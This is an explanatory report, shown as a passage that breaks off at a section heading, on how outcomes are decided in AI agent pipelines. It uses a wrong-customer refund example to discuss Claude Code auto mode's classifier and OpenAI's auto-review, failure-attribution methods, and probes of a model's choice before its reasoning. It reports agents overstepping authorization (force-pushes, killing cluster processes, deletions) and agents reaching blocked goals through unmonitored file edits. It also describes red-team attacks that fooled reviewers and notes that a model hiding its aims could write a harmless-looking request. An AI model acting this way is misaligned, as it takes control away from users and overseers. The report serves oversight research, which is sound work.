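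The team tested Caper on tasks in which a tool secretly deleted or overwrote a protected file. Harm occurred in 7.8% of these tasks, compared with 35.3% to 94.1% for six existing systems, including Claude Code's auto mode. Caper blocked only 1.0% of matching tasks in which the same command was harmless. The team built this benchmark by extending an earlier one. On another group's benchmark, Caper's advantage was smaller, with harm in 6.7% of tasks compared with at least 14.8% for the others.

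A rehearsal of this kind can't cover the shop's refund, which has to leave the sandbox.

### Plans and permission prompts

According to Anthropic, Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval but only 3% of individual permission requests. This could mean that people use the plan review to decide what Claude should do, and that the later prompts are mostly a formality.

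Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used a model to read about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, list the meaningful decisions in each and judge whether the user or Claude had made them. Users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counts as finished, but only about 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and which commands to run. Permission prompts mostly concern execution, which users have largely handed over to Claude.

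However, the two rejection rates measure different things. Someone may reject a safe plan because they prefer another approach, and changing a plan takes almost no effort before work begins. The 39% shows that people have opinions about plans, but not that they notice dangerous ones, because nobody gave the 1,053 testers a dangerous plan to see if they would catch it.

Plans are also much rarer than permission prompts. In a task with one plan and 50 prompts, these rates would produce an average of 0.39 rejected plans and 1.5 rejected prompts. Most commands are harmless, so a low rejection rate may be correct. The tester study is more informative than the 3% because testers should always have rejected the planted prompt.

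A plan can also be too general to contain the mistake. "Find the customer's order, refund it and send a confirmation" is a good plan for Reed's complaint, and any sensible reviewer would approve it. Reid's order number appears in the run only after the subagent searches for the order.

As people get used to Claude Code, many stop approving individual actions altogether. Anthropic found that new users let everything run without approval in roughly 20% of sessions, rising to more than 40% among people with about 750 sessions behind them. Over a similar span, the share of turns in which the user interrupted Claude rose from 5% to around 9%. (A turn is the stretch of work that follows one message from the user.)

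Anthropic interprets the two trends together as a shift in how people supervise, from checking each action beforehand to watching and stepping in. It therefore opposes rules that require a person to approve every action, which it thinks would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* treats the same data as less significant, noting that experienced users don't intervene much more often. Four extra interruptions per hundred turns seem few to replace reviewing every action, though one well-timed interruption may be as useful as many routine approvals.

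Someone also has to interrupt the agent before the commit point, which is a reason to keep IMDA's checkpoints for payments and deletions even if people supervise its other actions by watching.

Claude itself can ask the user to choose. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones. A question such as "which of these two customers do you mean?" requires more input from a person than a request for permission, because they can't just answer yes. But the agent has to notice that it is unsure before it can ask, and the shop's orchestrator had little reason to be unsure.

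### How Claude Code's automated reviewer works

The approver is now often a model. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) records that, as of November, auto mode is the starting mode for interactive Claude Code sessions on every plan. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how it handled a proposed action at launch:

1. Actions that only read or search go ahead, as do those covered by narrow rules the user has already set.
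2. Edits to files inside the project also go ahead, because the user can review them later through version control, which keeps earlier versions of the code.
3. Everything else, including shell commands and calls to outside services, goes to a classifier, which is a model with the single job of allowing or blocking the action. It first gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to err on the side of blocking.
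4. If the quick answer is to block, the model considers the same material again and reasons before it answers. Its second answer stands.
5. When it blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the system turns to the user.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tools' outputs. Anthropic removes the explanations so the agent can't talk the classifier into a bad decision. It removes the outputs because a web page or file may contain hostile instructions. Including both made the classifier worse at catching actions that went beyond what the user wanted.

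This is a problem when the details matter. If an agent tries to cancel job abc123 and the user never mentioned that ID, the classifier can't distinguish an ID the agent looked up from one it invented. In the shop, such a classifier could compare the $40 in Reed's message with the $420 in the tool call. If Reid's order had also cost $40, it would not have that clue, because it wouldn't see the subagent's answer.

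Anthropic measured the classifier's errors on three sets of actions: ordinary internal use; real "overeager" actions, in which Claude had tried to help by doing more than the user authorized; and made-up attempts to send private data elsewhere.

| | Ordinary actions blocked (of 10,000) | Overeager actions missed (of 52) | Data leaks missed (of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick answer only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
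| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes nearly all the false alarms, but it also lets through more of the actions the first would have stopped. Anthropic calls the 17% miss rate "the honest number". It is based on only 52 actions, of which about nine were missed.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said earlier as permission. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" wants a proposed code change tidied, but hasn't agreed to a force-push, which can overwrite the project's history. In other cases, the user had approved a similar action once, and the classifier treated that approval as covering the next one.

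These errors complicate the idea that the approver decides. The classifier's main task is to infer what the user has already authorized, so its approval is an interpretation of the user's. When that interpretation is too broad, the action goes ahead even though no person approved it.

Outside testers have also deliberately attacked auto mode. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, shared successful attacks, and Anthropic strengthened the classifier. The classifier's miss rate on Apollo's attacks then fell from 12% to 7%. In tests by Trajectory Labs, none of 720 attempts to hijack the agent through hidden instructions succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. Only 0.09% succeeded on average without auto mode, so most of the resistance did not come from auto mode. Willison (2026), a developer who had predicted a coding agent security disaster for 2026, wanted more independent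 confirmation.

### OpenAI's Auto-review

OpenAI's Codex can work freely inside a sandbox and needs approval only for actions that would reach outside it. In manual mode, approval requests go to the user. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) describes a mode in which they go to a second agent, which considers what the user wanted, the security policy and the likely damage. OpenAI gives the decision to a separate agent because the main agent is under pressure to finish the task and may treat approval as another obstacle.

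In an illustration with 10,000 actions from use inside OpenAI, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and denied 7. After four of the denials, Codex found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user. Manual approval would have interrupted the user 720 times.

Trębacz and colleagues generated dangerous cases to test whether the reviewer denies the right actions, because ordinary use at OpenAI contains too few. The reviewer denied 90.3% of overeager actions and 96.1% of a separate set of difficult cases. Among attacks using hidden instructions, it denied 99.3% in three serious categories, but 90.2% when the test also covered categories such as destructive deletion. The researchers say most of the additional actions it missed weren't serious enough to deny.

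The 90.3% doesn't show that OpenAI's system is better than Anthropic's, whose classifier caught 83% of overeager actions, because Anthropic used real incidents and OpenAI used artificial ones. Trębacz and colleagues also report that testers misled their reviewer into approving commands, and that it can't see what happens inside the sandbox. A model hiding its aims could write a request that looked harmless.

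### Why another test found an 81% miss rate

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, April 2026) reported that auto mode had missed 81% of unsafe actions. The researchers wrote 128 requests that made clear what the user wanted but often not how far the permission went. In one, the user asks the agent to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812" on a computer cluster also running similarly named jobs for other tickets and people. Fixed rules determined which jobs the agent could touch. The other tasks involved deleting old code branches, restarting services and clearing out stored files.

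The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something, of which 142 were unsafe under the rules. Auto mode blocked 27 of the unsafe actions and let the other 115 (81%) through. But 51 of those 115 were edits to project files, which auto mode allows without consulting the classifier. When the usual command for cancelling a job or deleting a stored object wasn't available, the agent often edited the file that listed them. The classifier missed 64 of the 91 unsafe actions that did reach it (70.3%), and blocked 31.9% of the safe ones.

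Ji and colleagues say their result isn't directly comparable with Anthropic's 17%. Anthropic's 52 cases came from ordinary work in which Claude had gone too far. The stress test deliberately put permitted and forbidden targets side by side, so the classifier had to determine exactly what the permission covered. That is hard because the classifier never receives the tools' outputs, which list the jobs and their owners.

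The miss rate also depends on the mix of tasks. Clearing out stored files accounted for 78 of the 115 misses, and without that task the rate drops to 64%. The study used one Claude model, simulated tools and the April version of auto mode. A model did the grading, although a person who checked 50 of its judgments agreed with 44.

Even so, the test exposes a weakness that we would expect from Anthropic's explanation of the 17%. The classifier missed 94.4% of the unsafe actions when the request named a single target, and 77.6% when it covered a broad group. Reid's refund is a single-target mistake, an ordinary action on one record that belongs to the wrong person.

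In the tester study, auto mode caught 89% of the commands, all of which were clearly dangerous. Its catch rate is likely to be much lower when the action is routine and only the target is wrong.

### Whether a reviewer who nearly always says yes decides anything

One argument against the view is that if users approve 97% of permission prompts, they aren't deciding anything, because automatic approval would leave nearly every run unchanged. On this argument, the approval records a decision the agent has already made, and the approver's name mainly helps to assign blame.

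But a high approval rate doesn't show this by itself. If one action in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of all actions. OpenAI's reviewer denied 7 of 720 requests, and those denials are the reason for having it. Refusing one destructive action could easily matter more than a year of approvals. At Anthropic, for example, auto mode once stopped Claude from killing processes across about two thousand units of a computing cluster, and also blocked deletions that would have destroyed training jobs on hundreds of chips.

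Refusals matter only if they fall on the right actions. The published figures allow only a rough comparison, because they come from different groups of people and different versions of auto mode. Testers refused 13.6% of dangerous commands, while users refuse about 3% of all prompts, most of which are presumably safe. People thus seem four to five times as likely to refuse when the command is dangerous. For auto mode the figures are 89% and 0.4%, a ratio of more than 200. Human approvers respond only weakly to danger, and hardly at all by the end of a long session.

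The reply therefore works better for a good automated reviewer than for a tired person, at least when the danger is obvious. It also works only if a refusal prevents the outcome, and a refused agent can try another route. The file edits that never reached the classifier in the stress test show how easily a second route can exist. Both companies tell the agent to look for a safer way and halt it after repeated denials, but a single refusal blocks only one action, and the agent can still pursue the same result.

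The approval was decisive in the sense that the shop's reviewer could have refused the $420, and no refund would have gone out that day. But the reviewer's screen showed only an order number, an amount and two words of complaint. A correct refund would have looked as reasonable there as Reid's, and the reviewer would have approved either one. The customer had already been picked in the subagent's search, so the reviewer decided only that a refund could go ahead.

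## The view that an earlier step decided the outcome

On this view, the subagent's search at step 1 decided that Reid would get the refund, and the later steps only carried the mistake forward.

In real runs, the step where a wrong answer first appears often only reports the result of an earlier mistake. *Defa* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a team of agents that had to count the films appearing in two rankings. At step 12, one agent fetched a table with the entries the team needed. At step 16, another agent compared the rankings and left out *Demon Slayer*, which was tenth in one of them. The wrong answer first appeared at step 19, when the team reported the resulting count of five instead of six.

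Engineers can test whether an earlier step decided the outcome by changing that step in a recorded run, letting the pipeline continue from there and checking whether the outcome changes. For example, if correcting a search leads to a correct refund but rewording the confirmation email doesn't change the refund, the search affected the outcome and the email didn't. Researchers call identifying the responsible step "failure attribution". They agree that changing the responsible step would have changed the result, but they disagree about which step to pick when several meet that condition.

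### Three rules for picking the step

Most later work uses a rule from Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* Let τ be the recorded run, and let Z be 1 for a run that fails and 0 for one that succeeds. Replace the action that agent i took at step t with a correct one, keep everything before it, and let everything after it adjust. Call the new run τ(i, t). The error is decisive if the correction turns failure into success:

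> Δ(i, t) = 1 if Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ(i, t)) = 0; otherwise Δ(i, t) = 0

A run can contain several decisive errors, so the rule takes the earliest:

> (i\*, t\*) = the pair with the smallest t among those where Δ(i, t) = 1

This is the earliest decisive error. The rule covers only steps in the recorded run, so the $500 limit the administrator set weeks earlier can't count as that error.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, ask instead when failure became inevitable. In slightly simplified notation, their rule is:

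> t\* = min { t : Z(τ≤t + c) = 1 for every feasible continuation c }

Here τ≤t is the run up to and including step t. An early mistake doesn't make failure inevitable if a later agent is supposed to catch it. In the paper's example, one agent makes up a fact, and two steps later a verifier misses it. Under what can be called the missed-recovery rule, the failure belongs to the verifier's step, because the system could have recovered until then.

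Both rules require somebody to know what a correct action would have been. Shah's tool, Causal Agent Replay, avoids this by redrawing a step. It goes back to step k, keeps everything before it, and lets the same model choose again and carry on to the end. Language models can give different answers to the same text, so many repetitions produce a failure rate. For a recorded run that failed, the effect of step k is how far that rate falls below 1:

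> effect(k) = 1 − P(failure | step k redrawn)

The rule then takes the latest step with a measurable effect:

> k\* = max { k : the confidence interval for effect(k) excludes 0 }

The last rescuable step is the last one at which choosing again makes a measurable difference to the outcome. Shah calls it the point of commitment, but it can come well before the commit point, while the system can still withhold the payment.

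### The refund, rerun 200 times

Suppose the shop applies these rules to Reid's refund. A person can't give 50 fresh answers to the same question, so the shop uses an automated reviewer in this version. It also uses a fake payment service. The shop redraws each of steps 1 to 4 in 50 reruns. The numbers are invented.

| Step where the pipeline chooses again | Refund still goes wrong |
|---|---|
| 1. The subagent looks up the order | 25 of 50 |
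| 2. The orchestrator chooses a refund | 30 of 50 |
| 3. The reviewer approves | 50 of 50 |
| 4. The agent calls the refund tool | 50 of 50 |

When the orchestrator chooses again at step 2, it still has Reid's order, but in 20 of the 50 reruns it detects that a $420 coffee machine doesn't match a complaint about a $40 order and asks Reed for the order number. The automated reviewer approves every wrong refund it receives, and step 4 only carries out the orchestrator's choice.

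The earliest decisive error is at step 1. If that step had returned Reed's order, the pipeline would have refunded $40 to the right person. A better choice at step 2 would also have prevented the failure, but it comes later.

Under the missed-recovery rule, step 3 decided the outcome. The reviewer's job was to catch wrong refunds, so the shop could still have recovered until the reviewer approved this one.

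Step 2 is the last step at which the run can still be rescued. The pipeline failed in 30 of 50 reruns from there, so the true failure rate is probably between about 46% and 72% (95% confidence interval), well below 100%. Steps 3 and 4 have no measurable effect on the outcome.

Step 1 has the largest effect, but that doesn't show that it decided the outcome, because rerunning it also reruns every later step, where each agent gets new material and chooses again. Suppose that in 50 reruns the subagent found Reed's order 8 times and returned Reid's order again 42 times, and that the orchestrator noticed the mismatch in 17 of those 42. Then 25 reruns would end well, but only 8 of them because of a better search.

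An irrelevant step can look important for the same reason. If the orchestrator had started the run by drafting a greeting, redrawing the greeting would also have rescued about half the runs, because the search and the choice come after it and would be redrawn too. Shah picks the latest step that has an effect, rather than the step with the largest effect, to avoid attributing the outcome to the greeting.

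A drawback of that solution is that the answer can depend on the number of reruns. A reviewer that refuses one wrong refund in a hundred would probably refuse none in 50 tries. Several thousand tries would make its effect measurable, and the last rescuable step would move from step 2 to step 3 even though the pipeline had not changed.

A more serious problem is that redrawing compares an agent only with its own usual behavior. A reviewer that always approves shows no effect under redrawing, yet it is probably the part of this pipeline most in need of replacement. Forcing a refusal at step 3 would reveal this. Shah's tool can force an action, replace a tool's result, edit the history or swap in a different model, but the rule for the last rescuable step uses none of these.

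The missed-recovery rule's answer for the same reviewer depends on what counts as feasible. If the reviewer approves everything, no continuation after step 2 succeeds, so the formula taken literally gives step 2. It gives step 3 only if a refusal counts as feasible because refusing bad refunds was the reviewer's job. Applying the rule therefore requires a judgment about what each agent was supposed to do, which can't be made from reruns alone.

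### Failures that need two errors

All three rules return a single step, but some failures require errors at two steps. Suppose an agent picks the wrong folder to delete, and a checker skips comparing the folder with the request. If either step had gone right, the files would have survived. Correcting one step while leaving the other error in place therefore makes each step look fully responsible, and the two shares add up to about 200% of the failure. If the other step is instead sampled again and usually comes out right, each step looks almost irrelevant, because the files usually survive without correcting it.

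Shah handles such cases with the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among the players who produced it. Let v(S) be the failure rate when the steps in the set S keep their recorded actions and the pipeline redraws all the others. Start with S empty, add the steps one at a time, and note how much each addition raises the failure rate. A step's share is its average contribution over every possible order:

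> φᵢ = average over all orders of [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where S contains the steps added before step i.

Shah tested this on a small simulation with a known answer, in which a three-step run failed only if two particular steps both went wrong. The correct total to divide among the steps was 0.91. That fits a 30% chance of error for each redrawn step, since two redrawn steps would both go wrong 9% of the time. At that rate, keeping one recorded error raises the failure rate from 9% to 30%, and keeping the second raises it to 100%. Each of the two steps therefore adds 0.21 if its error is kept first and 0.70 if it is kept second, so its average share is 0.455.

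The method's estimates were 0.44 and 0.45 for the two responsible steps and about 0 for the third. On the same run, Shah's single-step effects added up to more than the true total. Shapley values are meant to prevent this double counting.

The test is a good check of the arithmetic, but it is weaker evidence about real agents. The number of possible orderings grows very quickly with the number of steps, so Shah samples some of them, and each one needs many reruns. In a real pipeline, the method can also require combinations that make no sense, such as keeping the call that refunds Reid's order after a new search has returned Reed's.

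### How often anyone finds the right step

People and models usually look for the decisive step by reading the log. Zhang and colleagues built Who&When, the first dataset for testing this. It contains 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems working on general questions that need web searches and files. Three experts spent a total of 84 hours labelling the responsible agent and the decisive step in each run, and they were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels.

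In 2025 tests of models, the best method for finding the agent that decided the outcome was right 53.5% of the time, and the best method for finding the decisive step was right only 14.2% of the time. On runs from the one carefully hand-built system in the dataset, the best step accuracy was below 9%.

Part of the problem was that the logs in Who&When record what each agent wrote but not what it received. Chen and colleagues estimate that for at least 21% of the failures in Who&When, developers can't reliably identify the cause from outputs alone. Their benchmark, TraceElephant, has 220 failed runs that include each agent's full input. The runs come from Captain-Agent, which assembles a new team for each task; Magentic-One, which has a fixed team under an orchestrator; and SWE-Agent, a single coding agent.

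A model that was given the full trace and the task's correct answer, and could look up individual steps, identified the responsible component in 65.9% of failures and the responsible step in 30.3%. The researchers then removed parts of the trace.

| What the model could read | Right component | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| The full trace | 66% | 30% |
| No description of the system and its agents | 57% | 23% |
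| No inputs to the steps | 56% | 19% |
| Neither | 54% | 17% |

When a log leaves out inputs, accuracy in identifying the step falls more than accuracy in identifying the component. In the shop's case, a log of outputs would include the orchestrator's decision to refund $420, but it wouldn't show whether the orchestrator ignored Reed's message about a $40 order or never received it, which are errors at different steps.

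Chen and colleagues also tried reruns. The model proposed up to three suspect steps, then replayed the run up to each one and changed the input to steer the agent away from the suspected mistake. Step accuracy rose from 30.3% to 33.3%, a small gain for a method that is supposed to reveal causes directly. But the reruns stopped after three more steps, because many tasks would have failed later for other reasons. They could therefore show that a correction improved the next few steps, but not that it would have made the task succeed.

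This view directs attention to early steps, but errors there are the hardest to find. When the decisive step was in the first third of a Magentic-One run, the model found it 8% of the time, compared with 19% in the middle third and 52% in the last.

Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*, use the term "downstream contamination" to explain why a method that scores each step separately tends to pick a later step instead of the original mistake. In one of their examples, a browser agent clicks the wrong link at step 12 and lands on an irrelevant page. The click looks ordinary, but the later steps, in which the agent tries to recover and goes wrong again, look much worse.

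Agents that check other agents' work tend to be blamed for a similar reason. *Who Broke the System?* (Xia, Gao and colleagues, 2026) found that several methods repeatedly blamed the wrong agent when a run included a verification expert. Such agents work late in a run, when earlier mistakes first become visible. They are also among the most common true sources of failure, so a model can't just learn to ignore them.

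### Whether there is a right step to find

The experts often disagree. When TraceElephant's three annotators first worked independently, their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.64 on the step and 0.72 on the component. On this scale, 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The annotators then discussed the uncertain cases until everyone agreed, so the final labels appear more certain than the first judgments were.

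*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Kim et al., 2026) kept the disagreements between its annotators. Three experts independently marked every step they thought had contributed to failure in 289 runs, explained why, and described what the agent should have done. They differed on the failing step in up to about 60% of cases.

Much of this disagreement comes from different ideas of a correct run. One expert may think an agent should have searched the web first, while another accepts starting with code, so they see the first mistake at different steps. In the shop example, one person might call the subagent's search the error, while another might say the orchestrator should have included Reed's email address when it asked for the search. Correcting either would have produced the right refund. The rule picks the earlier of the two only if both count as mistakes.

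In and colleagues conclude that benchmarks with one right answer mark reasonable answers wrong, and that this explains much of the models' poor record. When they sampled models several times, the answers covered many of the steps that different experts marked. Matching any of several experts is easier than naming one exact step, so this result doesn't show that the models are good at the original task. The easier test may be closer to what an engineer needs, though, because a short list of possible steps is much quicker to check than a whole run.

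### Results from late 2026

Methods have improved a lot since 2025, but their scores depend heavily on the benchmark.

Deng and colleagues' system, DeFA, identifies which steps used which earlier results, then traces suspicious ones back to their sources and forward to their consequences. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) also traces how errors spread, and adds a separate search for loops in which agents keep repeating an attempt that isn't working. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues score each step for signs of error using the internal activity of a small open model as it processes the log, then pass part of a late step's score back to the earlier steps it drew on.

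In *RecordRoute*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2026) train a much simpler program. It learns from labelled runs which words and fragments of text distinguish the decisive step from the other steps in the same run.

The table gives the share of runs in which each method found the exact step. "Planted" means researchers inserted an error into a run and so knew where it was, as in the benchmark Who&When Pro.

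| Runs | Failures | What counts as the right step | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, all 184 runs | Natural | Earliest decisive error | 52.7% (Deng and colleagues) |
| Who&When, automatically built teams | Natural | Earliest decisive error | 50.0% (Liao and colleagues) |
| Who&When, hand-built team | Natural | Earliest decisive error | 34.5% (Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues) |
| TraceElephant, Captain-Agent | Natural | Missed recovery | 42.6% (Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues) |
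| TraceElephant, Magentic-One | Natural | Missed recovery | 30.4% (Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues) |
| TraceElephant, all three systems | Natural | Missed recovery | 27.1% (Duan and colleagues) |
| Who&When Pro, 300 text runs | Planted | The planted error | 80.3% (Deng and colleagues) |
| Who&When Pro, 6,257 text runs | Planted | The planted error | 90.9% (Duan and colleagues) |

The rise in accuracy on Who&When from 14.2% to about half is real progress, and better models explain only part of it. When Deng and colleagues gave the whole log to GLM-5.2, the language model DeFA used for its best result, it found the step just 17.9% of the time. But DeFA's accuracy fell to 17.2% on the longest runs (33 to 130 steps), and long runs are where people most need the help.

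The TraceElephant results are harder to compare with the earlier 30.3% and 33.3%. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues discarded the step inputs, didn't give their method the correct answer to the task, and tested on only half of each group, which is fewer than 50 runs. Getting 42.6% under those conditions is impressive, though with such a small sample, luck could have played a large part. Duan and colleagues' 27.1% is close to the 27.6% that Chen and colleagues got from reruns without the correct answer.

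Scores on planted errors are weak evidence of performance on natural ones. Duan and colleagues' program scored 90.9% on Who&When Pro but 27.1% on TraceElephant. Some of the drop is probably because it had far fewer labelled runs to learn from on TraceElephant, but models trained on neither benchmark also did much worse there.

Duan and colleagues also tested the program on planted errors in agent systems it hadn't seen in training. It found 49.0% of them, while always guessing the last step would have found 49.4%. The program had apparently learned more about what errors look like in particular systems than about what makes an error decisive.

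### Problems with reruns

All the scores on natural failures measure agreement with experts who read the logs. If a rerun showed that the experts were wrong about a step, the benchmark would still count the rerun's answer as a mistake. Some of the methods don't rerun anything. In the last stage of their method, which they call "counterfactual verification", Liao and colleagues ask a model whether a repair would have made the run succeed. Xia and colleagues' judge works in much the same way.

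In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue that someone reading a finished log can't distinguish a cause of the failure from something that merely happened alongside it. They say anyone who claims that an agent failed because of something in its history should restore the run to that point, change only that part of the history, and let the agent continue. They would also accept an estimate from a method already validated against such reruns. This seems right for causal claims, but reruns have their own difficulties.

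The most obvious problem with reruns is that actions have effects. If the shop had run its 200 reruns against a live payment service that didn't check for duplicates, it would have sent Reid another 155 refunds, worth $65,100. Shah used fake tools for this reason and says that real tools with side effects are out of scope. A fake payment service is easy to build, but it can only return the responses its builders thought of. A rerun in which the orchestrator writes to Reed for the order number also needs someone to reply as Reed.

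Models don't replay exactly either. Shah notes that a hosted model can give different answers to the same text even with its randomness setting at zero, because rounding differences depend on which other requests the provider is processing. A model running alone on a local machine with a fixed random seed did replay exactly. Shah proposes comparing failure rates over many reruns instead of relying on one, and reporting how often a replay matches the original actions. Pakhomov and Nijkamp point out that Shah's paper gives no figure for that match and tests the method on only two simulations.

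The model's environment can also behave differently when a run is replayed. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 mid-run states of a benchmark and restored them, using a fixed script instead of a model and making tools fail at random. The restored copies were identical to the saved states and started from the same random seed, but they behaved differently from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 of the 24 when tools failed 20% of the time.

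The saved states did not include the original run's position in its sequence of random numbers, so the restored copies started the sequence again from the beginning. Once the researchers saved that position too, every copy matched the original run. Comparing the copies with one another would not have revealed the fault, because five copies of each state had agreed even before the fix.

In this test the differences never changed the final grade, because the script retried after a tool failed. The experiment didn't include a real agent, which might respond to a failed tool by taking another route. The result is a good reason to compare a restored run with the original before relying on it, but it gives no reason to think that existing rerun results are wrong.

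Even with better reruns, the three rules would not all identify the same step. A defender of this view can fairly reply that the rules serve different purposes. The earliest decisive error is the first mistake to repair, the missed recovery is a duty that somebody failed to perform, and the last rescuable step is where another try could still have helped. But then "an earlier step decided it" is three separate claims. In the shop's case, the missed-recovery rule identifies the approval, which is also the decisive step on the rival view. Under all three rules, the refund call at step 4 decided nothing.

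Another weakness is that these studies cover only failed runs. Chen and colleagues recorded 380 runs and kept the 220 that failed. In the shop's reruns, the orchestrator caught the wrong order 20 times out of 50. In an ordinary week, such runs would end well, and nobody would check them for a bad search. Studying only failures would therefore not show how often a bad search does no harm, which the shop would want to know before deciding whether to improve the search or the check.

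The rules also don't cover success. If Reed had received the $40, the pipeline would have gone through the same search, choice and approval, but no step would have counted as deciding under any of the rules, because there would have been no error to correct and no failed run to rescue.

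## The view that the model has chosen before it acts

This report has so far treated the orchestrator's choice at step 2 as a single event. On this view, it has two parts. The model first settles on a refund in its internal computation, then writes the text that leads to the refund call. If so, the text describes a choice already made, and people who study it to learn how the model chose may be reading an explanation that came afterwards.

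Many current models write out their reasoning, known as the chain of thought, before they answer or call a tool. It often looks like deliberation. The orchestrator might write that the item arrived broken, that a replacement would take a week, and that a refund is simpler. The main evidence for the view is that researchers can often predict a model's action from its internal state before it writes any of this reasoning.

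### Reading and changing a model's state

A language model processes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each token, every layer of the model computes a long list of numbers. These lists make up the model's internal state, and the state at the end of the prompt determines the probability of each possible first token of the reply.

A linear probe is a simple formula that tries to read one fact from such a list. It multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, used probes of this form to predict whether a model would call a tool:

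> P(tool call) = σ(w · x), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here x is the list of numbers and w is the list of weights. Researchers choose the weights using recorded runs in which they know what the model did, then test the probe on other runs. If the probe succeeds on those runs, the numbers contain a pattern that accompanies the model's choice, but the model may not use that pattern to choose.

Activation steering is a way to check. Researchers average the state before tool calls (μ₊) and the state before other replies (μ₋), and add a multiple of the difference to the state h while the model runs:

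> h′ = h + α(μ₊ − μ₋)

A positive α pushes the model towards calling a tool, and a negative α pushes it away. If the model then acts differently, the pattern has some influence on the choice.

### What a probe can read before the first word

Esakkiraja and colleagues tested two small open models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, on requests from two benchmarks, When2Call and BFCL. Only some of the requests need a tool. They scored each probe by its AUROC, the chance that it gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen run with a tool call than to a randomly chosen run without one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

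Before the models had written any reasoning, the best probes scored above 0.95 in three of the four combinations of model and benchmark, and above 0.90 in the fourth. The score dropped when the models were about 5% of the way through their reasoning, then rose to nearly 1 by the end. The probes' first and last readings agreed more than 80% of the time. In a third model, GPT-OSS-20B, early readings agreed with the last one less often.

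A probe could reach these high scores without detecting a choice. In one test case, the user says "play baby Shark" and the only available tool sets the volume. Anyone who read that request could tell that the model shouldn't call a tool, so the probe may have learned to recognize requests that the available tools can't fulfill. Comparing the probe with a program that reads only the text would test this, but the paper's main results don't include that comparison.

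In *Tool Calling Is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared predictions from a model's state with predictions from the request alone, for the related question of which tool a request needs. They averaged the model's state over two or three example requests for each tool, then matched new requests to the closest average. A separate program that read only the request did about as well. The model's state does contain information about the right tool, but much of it may just reflect the topic of the request.

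### Choices that form during the reasoning

Mendi and Bent (2026) included the text comparison in *Why2Speak* and got a very different result. Their assistant follows a conversation among several people and has to decide whether to speak or stay silent. They tested two forms of Qwen3-8B, a larger relative of one of Esakkiraja and colleagues' models. One form reasoned before deciding, and the other was a direct classifier trained to give its decision immediately.

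| AUROC for predicting the decision | Text alone | State before any writing | State after reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning model | 0.631 | 0.664 | 0.976 |
| Direct classifier | 0.621 | 0.997 | no reasoning |

The direct classifier's choice was readable as soon as it had processed the conversation. In the reasoning model, the probe did little better than the text alone even three quarters of the way through the reasoning, and its score rose only at the end.

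Early on, the probe was detecting the type of situation, such as whether somebody had stated a wrong fact or needed a term defined. Its accuracy at identifying the right type out of five was 51% before the reasoning and only 34% by the end. The model may therefore have recognized the situation first and worked out its response later.

One reason for caution is that the test of how the choice developed used only 196 examples. Another is that in full conversations, unlike the short extracts in the main test, the early state contained slightly more information about the decision than the text did. The final score of 0.976 is also weaker evidence than it looks, because by then the model has usually written something close to its conclusion, and a probe may simply detect that.

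Still, the two studies used similar models, so the most likely explanations for the difference are the tasks and the stricter controls. It is often obvious from a request whether any tool fits it, but deciding whether to interrupt a conversation takes judgment. The shop's orchestrator faces both kinds of question. Reed obviously wants money back, but the orchestrator has to compare two records to notice that the order belongs to somebody else.

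Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, followed a model's preference as it changed. Their agent, gpt-oss-20b, had to cross a small grid, pick up a key and get through a locked door. The researchers cut off its reasoning at many points and made it choose a move on the spot. They defined commitment as the earliest point after which the preferred move never changes again:

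> commitment = min { k : aⱼ = aₖ for every j > k }

where aₖ is the move the model prefers at point k. Commitment in this sense happens inside a single step, so it is separate from the commit point.

Across 1,276 decisions, the model committed to a move at a median of 49% of the way through its reasoning, after changing its preferred move six times on average. In the first tenth of the reasoning, it gave its eventual move an average probability of 0.35, not far above the 0.25 for a random choice among four moves. By the final quarter, the average was 0.92.

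These results partly support both sides. About half of the reasoning came after the preference had settled. In the 753 decisions where the model stated its choice explicitly, the preference had almost always settled first, typically 523 tokens earlier, so a person reading along would have learned of the choice late. But the preference usually hadn't settled before the reasoning began, and it did change during the first half of the text.

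The commitment point can only be identified in hindsight, because nothing marks a change of preference as the last one when it happens. Even a model that chose at random would have a commitment point by this definition, but that point would nearly always fall close to the end, so a median of 49% is informative.

### What happens when researchers interfere

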